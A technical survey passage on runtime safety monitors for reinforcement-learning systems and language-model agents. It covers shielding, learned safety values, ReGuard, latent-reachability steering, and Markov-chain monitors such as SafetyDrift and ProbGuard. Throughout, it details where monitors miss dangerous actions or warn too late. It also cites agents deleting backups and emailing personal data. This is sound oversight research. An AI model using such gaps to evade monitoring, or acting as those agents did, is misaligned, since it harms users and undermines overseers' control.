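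Random disturbances mean that even a fixed fallback can lead to many different futures. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) addresses this by simulating the fallback many times and fitting a box around the resulting states at each step. The shield accepts an action only if every box lies within the safe region and the last box also lies within the set of resting states.

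Tests of this shield used a cart with a pole and two kinds of simulated vehicle moving among obstacles. The shield kept the system safe in all 150 runs of each test, whereas the original shield, which ignores disturbances, did not. In the hardest test, the probability of reaching the goal was about 20% lower than with the unshielded controller.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the true state can fall outside the box with probability ε at each step, the bound on the total risk over a simulation of *T* steps is (*T* + 1)ε. With the experiments' 1,500 samples, a state with four variables and 99% confidence in the estimate, the paper's formula gives an ε of about 0.16, so the bound exceeds 100% after seven boxes and guarantees nothing. Li and Bastani explain the gap by saying that the fallback corrects disturbances better than the bound assumes. They also reused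 boxes computed from a single starting state to save time, which invalidates the formal guarantee.

A guarantee for a long run also has to account for the risk at every decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) divides a total permitted risk among the steps of the run. If the total is 1% over 1,000 steps, the fallback can have at most a 0.001% chance of failing at each step. The shield learns how the system moves and how uncertain its own predictions are, but the designer must still supply a fallback and a set of resting states. The safety proof holds for any simulation length *N*, though a shorter simulation makes the shield more restrictive, as with the braking car.

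Prediction errors caused by an inaccurate model also grow with the horizon. Suppose the simulator assumes braking at 5 m/s², but the road is slightly wet and the car achieves only 4.5 m/s². The predicted position is wrong by 0.25 m after 1 s, 1 m after 2 s and 4 m after 4 s. The shield would start braking about 40 m from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 6 m/s. Repeating the simulation at every step would show that the car is closer to the wall than expected, but by then the car would already be braking as hard as it can.

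Goodall and Belardinelli show that estimating the probability of a safe future over *n* steps to within ε requires a learned model whose next-state probabilities are wrong by at most ε/*n*. With their tolerance of 0.09 and a look-ahead of 30 steps, the limit is 0.3 percentage points per step. Doubling the look-ahead halves this limit, so they stopped the simulation after 15 steps and used the learned estimate for the rest.

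The range of possible futures grows more slowly if the simulation includes corrections along the way. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), a feedback controller steers the system back towards its planned path whenever it deviates. Li and Bastani's fallback does the same. This keeps the range narrow enough for a long simulation to be useful, provided the real controller can make those corrections.

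### Resting states and simulators for software agents

A shield for a software agent would need a resting state and an accurate simulator, and most office or coding work has no clear counterpart to either.

The most obvious fallback is to halt the agent. If halting takes effect at once and is always safe, the fallback needs no further steps, so the shield only has to simulate the proposed action and does the same job as a last-moment gate.

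But a halted agent isn't necessarily at rest in the sense the proof requires, as the earlier nightly job and queued deletions show. It is at rest only if no scheduled job, queued command or colleague could turn the present state into a harmful one. An agent in a virtual machine with no outside connections comes close to meeting this condition, but an agent with an email account does not.

The fallback can also consist of several steps, such as restoring a database from a backup. A shield could then test whether the restoration would still work after the proposed action. In the PocketOS case, the agent's request would have failed this test because it deleted the backups along with the database. But the simulator could have predicted this only if it had correctly represented how the hosting company stored backups.

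In *RECREG* (2026), a robot learns its own fallback along with the task, so the designer has less to specify. The fallback only has to be good enough from the robot's starting states. Early in training, however, a poor estimate of the fallback's abilities can lead the shield to accept unsafe actions.

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) describes a shield that needs neither a predefined resting state nor a list of safety rules. The shield accepts an action if a planner can find a way back from the resulting state to the previous one. The method assumes that unsafe states are impossible to leave, so if the system can return to a state known to be safe, the new state must be safe too. The new state can then serve as the known safe state for checking the next action.

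In the first test, a simulated robot moved at random among 15 obstacles in 300,000 runs of ten steps. The shield accepted no unsafe actions, but the number of safe actions it rejected depended on how closely the robot had to return to its previous state. With a tolerance of 0.075, the shield rejected 264,064 safe actions, about 9% of a possible 3 million checks. Doubling the tolerance reduced this to 27,974 (0.9%), but a looser tolerance also makes it easier to accept a dangerous action by mistake.

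They then trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, with extra reward for letting the pole tilt close to its limit of 12°. The agent broke the limit in 77.3% of training episodes without a shield and in none with one. The shielded agent's final reward was nearly as high (534 compared with 542). When the shield could not find an acceptable action after several attempts, it ended the episode and reset the simulation, an option many real systems lack.

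For a software agent, this test would accept a file edit if the old version still exists and reject every email, because no action can unsend one. Most emails are harmless, so a person would have to approve them or another check would have to separate them from the harmful ones. The test could also accept dangerous actions. If the simulator represents only a file's sharing settings, creating a public link appears reversible, although an outsider may read the file before the agent removes the link.

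The Atari emulator represents everything that can affect the game, and the shield can restore it to an earlier state as often as necessary. A shield can use a copy of a virtual machine in much the same way for commands that only change local files, but the copy cannot reproduce a hosting company's servers or a customer's reaction to a message. A language model can predict how the servers or the customer will respond, but its errors may accumulate over several steps, like those of any other learned model. A shield could instead guard against every possible reaction, as the water-tank shield does with every possible inflow, but it would then reject almost any message to a person who might misuse it.

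## Learned safety values in place of a fixed horizon

A shield that simulates its fallback needs a simulator at run time, and its designer has to choose how many steps to simulate. A monitor can avoid both requirements if a program computes a *safety value* for each state beforehand, a number that measures how well the best possible fallback would do from that state. At run time, the monitor only has to look up or estimate this number.

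### One number for an unlimited future

Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to an obstacle, with a negative margin meaning failure. The *safety value function* is

V(s) = max over all fallbacks of (min over all future times of ℓ).

The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the best fallback would reach from state s. A state is recoverable if V(s) is zero or more and past the point of no return if V(s) is negative.

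For the braking car, which needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, the safety value is 10 m when the wall is 50 m away and −5 m when it is 35 m away. The car's barrier function gives the same numbers, but the safety value is also defined for systems with no known formula.

The minimum covers all future times, so the value has no horizon. A program can still compute it one step at a time, using a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

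V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

The worst moment is either now or later, and if it comes later, the next state's value already accounts for it. If the present margin to the wall is 50 m and the best next value is 10 m, the current value is the smaller of the two, 10 m.

To check a proposed action, the monitor evaluates V at the state the action leads to. If the result is negative, the fallback uses V to choose the action with the highest value instead.

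Control engineers call this approach *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* and traditionally compute V on a grid of states. A grid with six variables and 100 points per variable requires a trillion values. *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at roughly six variables. For systems with more variables, researchers train a neural network to estimate V from experience.

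### How discounting brings a horizon back

The Bellman equation above is a poor basis for training because wrong values can also satisfy it. If a car stays parked 10 m from a wall, its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes V = min{10, V}. The correct value of 10 solves it, but so does every smaller number, including −1,000. A program that starts with an estimate that is too low may never correct it.

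Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

For the parked car, 10 is now the only solution. The discount factor γ acts like the probability that the run continues after each step. The average run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Harm far beyond that has little effect on the value.

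Discounting can hide a danger. Suppose failure is unavoidable in *k* steps, and the margin stays at 1 until it drops to −1 at the failure. The discounted value is 1 − 2γ^*k*. With γ = 0.99, this is negative only if the failure is at most 68 steps away. At 69 steps, the monitor would classify the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. If the margin before the failure were 9 instead of 1, the monitor would detect the danger only 10 steps ahead. So 1/(1 − γ) is a rough guide to how early the monitor gives warning, which also depends on how the designer measures the margin.

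Discounting errs in the opposite direction if the system must also reach a goal. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) proves that the system can safely reach the goal from every state its discounted value accepts. A run that ends early counts as a failure unless it has reached the goal, so a small γ makes the monitor too cautious. Shields differ in the same way depending on whether they have a terminal condition.

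Another formula keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states exact. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time but stays positive. A negative margin stays negative however late it occurs, so the value has the right sign for any discount. But at γ = 0.99, a failure with margin −1 that is 500 steps ahead contributes only −0.0066. A neural network's estimate can easily be wrong by more than that, so distant harm remains hard to detect in practice.

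### Training with a longer look-ahead

A high γ doesn't guarantee early warnings either. Each training update with the discounted equation carries information about a failure back only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network on the worst margin over a random number of future steps. The parameter λ sets the average number of steps to 1/(1 − λ).

The test used a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance or avoid thrown balls. The monitor's score was the warning time it gave before a failure, divided by the time from the start of the run to the failure.

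| Training method | Average look-ahead | Simulated robot on flat ground | Real robot, pushed | Real robot, balls thrown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 100 steps | 99.98% | 80.9% | 73.6% |
| λ = 0.95 | 20 steps | 99.97% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| λ = 0.5 | 2 steps | 56.5% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| λ = 0 | 1 step | 26.4% | 74.3% | 41.3% |
| Discounted equation, γ raised to 0.99 | 1 step | 22.1% | 62.1% | 13.5% |

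The discounted equation had a nominal horizon of 100 steps by the end of training, yet it gave less than a quarter of the possible warning in simulation. With λ = 0.99, the score was nearly perfect. A monitor that always raised the alarm would score 100%, but constant alarms don't explain this result, because the estimates of the margin were also much more accurate. The score was high partly because a disturbance at the start of each run made the danger visible early.

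When someone pushed the real robot, a look-ahead of two steps did slightly better than one of 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensor readings made the robot's movements hard to predict further ahead. A longer look-ahead helped in the tests with balls, which followed smooth paths that cameras tracked. Chen and colleagues recommend an average look-ahead close to the usual time between the first sign of danger and the failure.

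These values describe what happens if the robot's present controller carries on. A warning therefore doesn't mean that a better fallback would also fail.

### ReGuard, a guardrail that reads text

Pandya and colleagues apply the safety value to language-model agents. Their guardrail, *ReGuard*, is a version of Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-1B. It takes a written description of the situation as input and estimates the resulting safety value for each possible answer. The monitor uses the sign of this estimate to decide whether to intervene, and the fallback is the answer with the highest estimate.

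The main test is a driving task with two round obstacles. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s, so it cannot stop. Every half second, or 5 m, the agent reads its distances to the obstacles, the road edges and the goal, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. ReGuard learned from 400,000 rounds of training in a simulator, which took 66 hours on one graphics card.

Training used γ = 0.99 between driving steps but no discount between the words of an answer. The nominal horizon is therefore 100 driving steps, or 50 s, regardless of answer length. The goal in the sample prompt is 90 m away, only 18 steps if the car drives straight there. The driving version must also reach the goal, so any remaining effect of the discount would make it more cautious.

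In the first comparison, each system steered the car the whole time, so the results measure the quality of the fallback, not the timing of interventions.

| System in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, but with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted policy, graded against the system above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
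| Short-sighted policy, graded by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Both short-sighted policies learned from a grade for each action instead of from the outcome of the drive. One did almost as well as the system with exact positions, because that system had already calculated the long-term consequences reflected in each grade. The other, realistic version had to rely on a language model's opinion of whether an action was safe, and it failed three times as often as ReGuard. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and ran with little reasoning, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

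### A good fallback with a late monitor

In the test most relevant to how far ahead a monitor must look, three Llama models of different sizes acted as drivers, and a guardrail intervened only when its monitor detected danger. The researchers compared ReGuard with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier. They had trained this monitor on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next action would cause a failure.

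Pandya and colleagues also gave the one-step monitor fallback policies, including the short-sighted policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered all the time. This did not substantially improve the success rate, and ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three drivers. They conclude that the one-step monitor detected critical states too late for the fallback to recover.

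The geometry of the task supports this explanation. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 m, and the obstacles have a radius of 10 m at the scale of the prompts. If the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle, it must begin its tightest turn when the edge is still

√((10 + 12)² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 m

away. A monitor that checks only the next 5 m objects to driving straight on when the edge is less than 5 m away. By then even a perfect fallback would hit the obstacle.

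A monitor that decides every 5 m must refuse another straight step once the gap is below 13.4 m, because that step would leave the car less than 8.4 m at the next decision. The car passes closest to the obstacle about 12 m into the turn, so for a single obstacle the monitor needs to look about 17 m ahead, or four steps. One step is too short a horizon for this manoeuvre, and 100 steps is far more than it requires.

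The experiment doesn't fully separate the monitor's effect from the fallback's. ReGuard learned the two together, and the published comparisons don't pair its monitor with the short-sighted fallback. Testing that pairing would show how much of the improvement comes from earlier intervention alone.

The one-step monitor without a fallback had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it predicted a collision, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The monitor's success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded drivers, so anyone comparing guardrails by failure rate alone would have chosen one that didn't help cars reach their goals more often.

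### Eight shopping carts and a simulated driver

The point of no return is easier to follow in a second task, in which the agent has five clicks to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout. The published example from Pandya and colleagues begins with seven items costing $469.89 in total. An unguarded Llama model with 8 billion parameters removed them in this order:

| Removal | Price of removed item | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
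|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68.50 | $31.46 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $31.46 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $50.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $118.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 |

The third removal made it impossible to meet the budget. It lowered the total but used up a click that the agent needed for a more expensive item. With two clicks left before the cart was final, the best the agent could do was finish 99 cents over budget. If only the total at checkout counts, the safety value fell from $18.54 to −$0.99 at that step. A check on the current total would not have revealed the change, because the cart was over budget from the beginning.

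ReGuard and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 without special training, each met the budget for seven of eight starting carts. The small Llama models met it for four or five. With only eight carts, a difference of two or three is weak evidence.

In a third task, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. ReGuard gave advice at 62.1% of the steps, and the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers included the correct steering action in the instructions they gave ReGuard, so this task tested its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to find a safe course.

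### Where the learned value is too optimistic

In the driving task, ReGuard's monitor rejected only 1% of the actions after which the best policy could still have kept the car safe, but it missed many dangerous actions. Pandya and colleagues report a true negative rate of 0.56, which means the monitor classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback failed.

The paper explains that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The safety value describes the best possible fallback, so the monitor can let the agent continue to a state from which an expert driver could recover but ReGuard can't.

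A simulator can correct this error. In a test with a simulated car, Hsu and colleagues found that 6.6% of their learned value's predictions were false predictions of success, where the learned policy actually failed. For a simulated lunar lander, the rate was 20%. They therefore recommend running the learned policy in the simulator before accepting an action, as model predictive shielding does with its fallback. If the simulator is accurate, this removes the false predictions of success, but the monitor again needs a simulator at run time.

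Training ReGuard requires a reliable way to tell whether a run ended in harm. This is simple for a collision or a cart total but much harder for most office work. ReGuard has no formal safety guarantee, and it learns one fixed definition of harm, so a company with a different rule about customer data would have to retrain it.

### Catching harmful text before it is complete

A monitor can also apply a safety value to a language model while it writes. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treat each token, a word or part of a word, as one step. The state is the model's internal (latent) representation of the latest token. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability, estimated by a classifier trained on tweets, that the text so far is offensive.

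A small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the lowest margin the response will reach if nobody intervenes. A negative estimate means that the model is heading for offensive text and that a correction may still help. With γ = 0.99, the nominal horizon is 100 tokens.

Two ways of training the network were compared. One uses the discounted Bellman equation and learns from the worst point in a response, while the simpler one learns only from how the response ends.

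| | Worst point in the response | End of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses detected (Llama2-7b) | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| Harmless responses flagged (Llama2-7b) | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| First warning, average for each of five models | token 7 to 12 | token 10 to 29 |

The first version warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, but it also flagged harmless text more often. About 14% of Llama2-7b's responses on one test set were harmful. At that rate, roughly six in ten of the first version's warnings would be false.

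The monitor can also steer the model. When the value falls too low, the monitor tries small random changes to the model's internal state and keeps the one with the highest value. On prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive responses, this made 54% to 85% of the responses acceptable, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 48% for two earlier methods. The steered text was often less coherent. For example, one response included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

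If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a lead of 7 to 10 tokens lasts at most a fifth of a second, which is enough time for an automatic correction but not for a human to intervene. A system that holds back each response until it is complete could prevent harm without the forecast by running the same classifier on the finished text. In this test, it would have made no mistakes, because that classifier also determined which responses counted as harmful. The forecast is useful when readers receive the text as the model writes it, or when the system should redirect a response instead of discarding it.

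## Markov models of where an agent's run is heading

A monitor can also forecast an agent's next steps from records of earlier runs, without a simulator or a neural network. The designer sorts each moment of a run into one of a few states and counts how often each state followed another. The result is a *Markov chain*, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems*, a University of Waterloo dissertation, describes a monitor that extends the current run using a model trained on sample runs and calculates how likely the extensions are to break a rule.

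### From logged runs to transition probabilities

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori describe each moment of a run by three properties: the most sensitive data the agent has read so far (five levels, from none to credentials), the most powerful tool it has used so far (four levels, from reading to network access), and how far its actions can be undone (three levels). The first two can never fall during a run, because they record the highest level reached. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 possible combinations to one of five risk levels, called safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

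In the customer-feedback case, the agent is still "safe" after searching internal records. It moves to "mild" when it reads personal details and stays there when it saves them to a working file. Sending the email moves it directly to "violated", because any irreversible network action after reading sensitive data counts as a violation under the rules. An agent that reads credentials moves to "elevated", then to "critical" if it runs code.

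The transition probabilities come from counting. If agents were in the mild state 100 times and the next step was a violation 13 times, the estimate is 13%. Dhodapkar and Pishori counted 2,375 transitions in 285 training runs and obtained these estimates:

| Current state | Next: safe | Next: mild | Next: elevated | Next: critical | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
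| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

A Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The states here include some history, since they record the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool so far, but a statistical test still rejected the assumption. When the model also used the previous state, its accuracy in predicting the next state rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Even the 75.3% is less impressive than it looks, because the most likely next state in every row of the table is the current one, so a model that names the most likely state always predicts no change.

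### The chance of a violation within h steps

An agent in the mild state has a 13% chance of violating the rule at the next step. It could instead violate the rule at the second step, after either staying mild (0.74 × 0.13 = 9.6%) or becoming elevated (0.13 × 0.07 = 0.9%). The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore 13% + 9.6% + 0.9% = 23.5%.

The same calculation works for any horizon. Write P(i, j) for the probability of moving from state i to state j, and *p*ₕ(i) for the chance of a violation within *h* steps from state i. Then

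*p*ₕ(i) = sum over all states j of P(i, j) × *p*ₕ₋₁(j),

where *p* is always 1 for the violated state and *p*₀ is 0 for every other state. Applied to the matrix above, the formula gives these results:

| Current state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 5.1% | 12.2% | 19.6% | 26.7% |
| Mild | 13.0% | 23.5% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Elevated or critical | 7.0% | 13.5% | 19.6% | 25.2% | 30.4% |

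For the mild state, Dhodapkar and Pishori report 46.3% after five steps. The difference of about one point arises because the published matrix gives only two decimal places.

With an unlimited horizon, the chance of a violation is 100% from every state, so only a finite horizon can distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones in this model. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised indefinitely, but this follows from how they built the model. Violation is the only state an agent can never leave, and every other state has a path to it. An agent in the critical state has about a 3% chance (0.93⁵⁰) of avoiding a violation for 50 steps, and less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding one for 100 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop. The runs in their paper lasted 8.3 steps on average, and almost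 half ended without a violation.

A chain with a second end state avoids this problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models agent runs that end in either success or fatal failure. Suppose that at each step, an agent in the critical state has a 7% chance of a violation, as before, and a 14% chance of finishing its task safely. Its chance of ever violating the rule is then 7/(7 + 14), or one in three, which is informative because it compares the two ways the run can end.

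The missing end state also affects risk estimates over finite horizons. The transition counts don't record a run ending, so the five-step figure assumes the agent takes five more steps. If an agent in the mild state needs only two more steps to finish, its risk under the matrix is 23.5%, not 45%. In the example with two end states, the chance of a violation within five steps falls from 30% to 23%.

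### SafetyDrift's test

Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories, and had Claude Sonnet carry out each task several times in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs. Pooling the runs made the mild state look more dangerous than the critical one, because mild states were especially common in communication tasks, which all ended in a violation. The researchers therefore fitted a separate matrix for each category.

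| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from all states |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | below 5% from any state |

The monitor receives the task category, determines the state that the proposed action would lead to, and looks up the chance of a violation in the matching table. It intervenes if this chance exceeds a threshold. The lookup takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond. The researchers tested the monitor on 72 runs held out of training, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

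| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% | under 0.01 ms |
| Claude Haiku judging the current step | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Claude Haiku with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
| Markov chain for each category | 94.7% | 11.8% | under 0.01 ms |

The Markov monitor warned of violations 3.7 steps in advance on average, and mostly between two and seven steps. With only 72 test runs, the 95% confidence intervals are 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false positives.

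### How much of this was a forecast

A much simpler monitor, which the paper doesn't test, would flag every communication and data-handling task at the start and ignore what the agent does. Based on the violation counts by category, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). This is about as good as the Markov monitor's 94.7% and 11.8%.

The match may be exact. The split gave each category and outcome the same share in training and testing, so a test set with a fifth of the data would contain 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them with violations. Flagging all 40 would catch 36 of the test set's 38 violations and flag 4 of its 34 safe runs, for a detection rate of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 11.8%.

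The paper recommends a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5. If the monitor applies one such threshold to all categories, it flags every data-handling run, because their five-step risk is at least 56%, and no technical runs, because their risk stays below 5%. A more accurate model of the agent's steps, which also used the previous state, had the same detection and false positive rates.

The good results are therefore weak evidence that the monitor can forecast an individual run. Data handling was the only category in which the outcome was really uncertain, and there the monitor may have flagged the 4 safe runs along with the 16 unsafe ones. A convincing test would measure how well it separates safe from unsafe runs of the same task. The same reservation applies to other work with this data, including DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated on it after re-annotating the hazard steps.

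The chain may still help with timing. In a communication task, the monitor raises the alarm when the agent reaches the mild state, typically three or four steps before the email. Flagging the task at the start would give more warning, but it would interrupt the agent before it had read anything sensitive. A rule that raises the alarm when an agent on a communication task first reads personal data would give about the same timing without any probabilities.

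The labels may also make violations look more predictable than they are. The classifier detects that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it doesn't examine the email's text. The assignment often required sending something, as with client correspondence, so an agent that removed all personal details would still count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate.

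They attribute the keyword rule's low detection rate partly to its reacting only when the agent calls a dangerous tool, "often too late". A check that runs just before the action executes can still stop an email at that point. The monitor already works out which state the proposed action would lead to, so it could block every action that leads to "violated". By the paper's labels, that rule would flag no safe runs.

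### ProbGuard's states and threshold

Wang, Wei and colleagues use a more general kind of state in *ProbGuard*. An expert writes a list of statements that are either true or false at any moment. For the household agent that leaves a pot on the stove, three are enough: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent has been away for ten minutes or more. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so three statements give up to eight states. The designer removes impossible combinations and marks impossible transitions, such as arriving at the destination after a collision.

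Counting alone would give a probability of zero to any transition that never happened in the recorded runs, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible transition. If the agent was in a state 20 times, had three possible next states and never moved to the unsafe one, the estimated probability of that move is 1/(20 + 3), or 4.3%.

Some rules include a deadline. One traffic law in the tests requires the car to stop within ten seconds once a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. For such rules, the model's state includes a countdown that starts when the obligation begins. If the countdown reaches zero before the car stops, the rule is violated. Including the countdown lets the chain's predictions depend on the remaining time, even though they use only the current state.

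At run time, the monitor calculates the probability that the run will never become unsafe and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. The horizon is usually unlimited, which works here because a run can also end safely.

In a left-turn scenario, for example, the model estimated a nearly stationary car's risk of collision at 47% when no vehicle or pedestrian with priority was ahead, and 57% when a priority vehicle was. The chances of staying safe were therefore 53% and 43%. The monitor raises an alarm when this chance falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 triggers no alarm in either state, 0.5 triggers one only when the priority vehicle is present, and 0.7 triggers one in both.

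Calculating a probability takes about 430 ms, but the chain doesn't change during a run, so the monitor can store the result for each state in advance. For household agents, this reduced the delay to less than 50 ms with up to 32 states. In the driving tests, the monitor needed about 100 ms.

### A guarantee that needs more runs

*ProbGuard* includes a mathematical guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the paper gives the following requirements:

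| Test domain | Runs required | Runs used per task or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |
| Household tasks | 530 to about 100,000 | 30 |

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the monitors in the experiments, as Wang, Wei and colleagues state. They chose a small number of runs to see whether the warnings would be useful anyway.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, requires 185 runs to estimate a single probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the same as the lowest figure in the table. With 30 runs, the margin grows to about 25 points. The thresholds in the driving tests were only 20 points apart, so sampling error alone could move an estimate across a threshold.

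Driving needs a different estimation method because its states rarely change. In the recorded data, the car stayed in the same state from one control cycle to the next more than 99.9% of the time, and some transitions had a probability below one in 100,000. Adding one to the count of such a rare transition can greatly distort the long-term forecast. The researchers therefore used the plain counts for driving, which give a guarantee only for the property the monitor checks.

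Strict safety limits require even more data. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) suggests rules such as keeping the probability of access without authentication below 1%. Confirming such a limit with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent runs without a violation. More runs also can't correct a poor choice of states. If the danger depends on something that none of the statements describes, the model's risk estimate will still be wrong.

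### Warning times and false alarms in driving

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested the monitor in seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The driving software was Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. They also ran the monitor on safe drives to measure false alarms.

| Scenario | Warning at θ = 0.3 | Warning at θ = 0.5 | Warning at θ = 0.7 |
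|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False positive rate on safe drives** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

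The longest warning, 38.66 s, came at θ = 0.7, the threshold that flagged every safe drive. A monitor that sounded an alarm at the start of every drive would give even longer warnings. The warning time at θ = 0.7 mostly reflects how long the drive continued after the alarm, so it isn't evidence that the monitor can predict far ahead.

Only the results at θ = 0.3 combine advance warning with a low rate of false alarms, and they vary widely. In four scenarios the warning came more than 6 s before the collision, which is enough for a complete emergency stop in the braking example. In the other three it came less than a second before. The 0.01 s warning in scenario 4 is shorter than the 0.1 s the monitor needs for its calculation. In scenario 3, 0.24 s remains before the collision after the calculation. In that time, a car braking at 5 m/s² can avoid hitting a stationary obstacle only if it was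 travelling below about 9 km/h.

In the yellow-light case, the law allows ten seconds to stop, so a monitor that reacted when the obligation began would already have given about ten seconds of warning. The forecast added roughly six seconds to that. The warning time was the same at all three thresholds, so the estimated chance of staying safe either dropped from above 70% to below 30% in one step or was below 30% from the start.

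Some of the false alarms at higher thresholds may come from the training data. The training scenarios came from a tool that generates traffic violations, so a model learned from them could overestimate the danger in ordinary traffic. The researchers attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation errors.

They also compared ProbGuard with *REDriver*, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. With ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 and REDriver at its most sensitive setting, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. ProbGuard's earlier warnings in the other comparisons came from thresholds with many false alarms. The comparison doesn't include false positive rates for REDriver.

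### Halting or re-prompting household agents

The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. When the monitor predicted danger, it either halted the robot or added a warning to the model's prompt. The warning named the safety rule, the current state and the transition that made a violation likely. The model could then revise its plan, for example by switching off the stove before leaving the kitchen, but the monitor didn't force it to.

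The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's results. They compare each setting with the unmonitored robot, which completed 59.38% of its tasks and behaved unsafely in 40.63%.

| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes avoided | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
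| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

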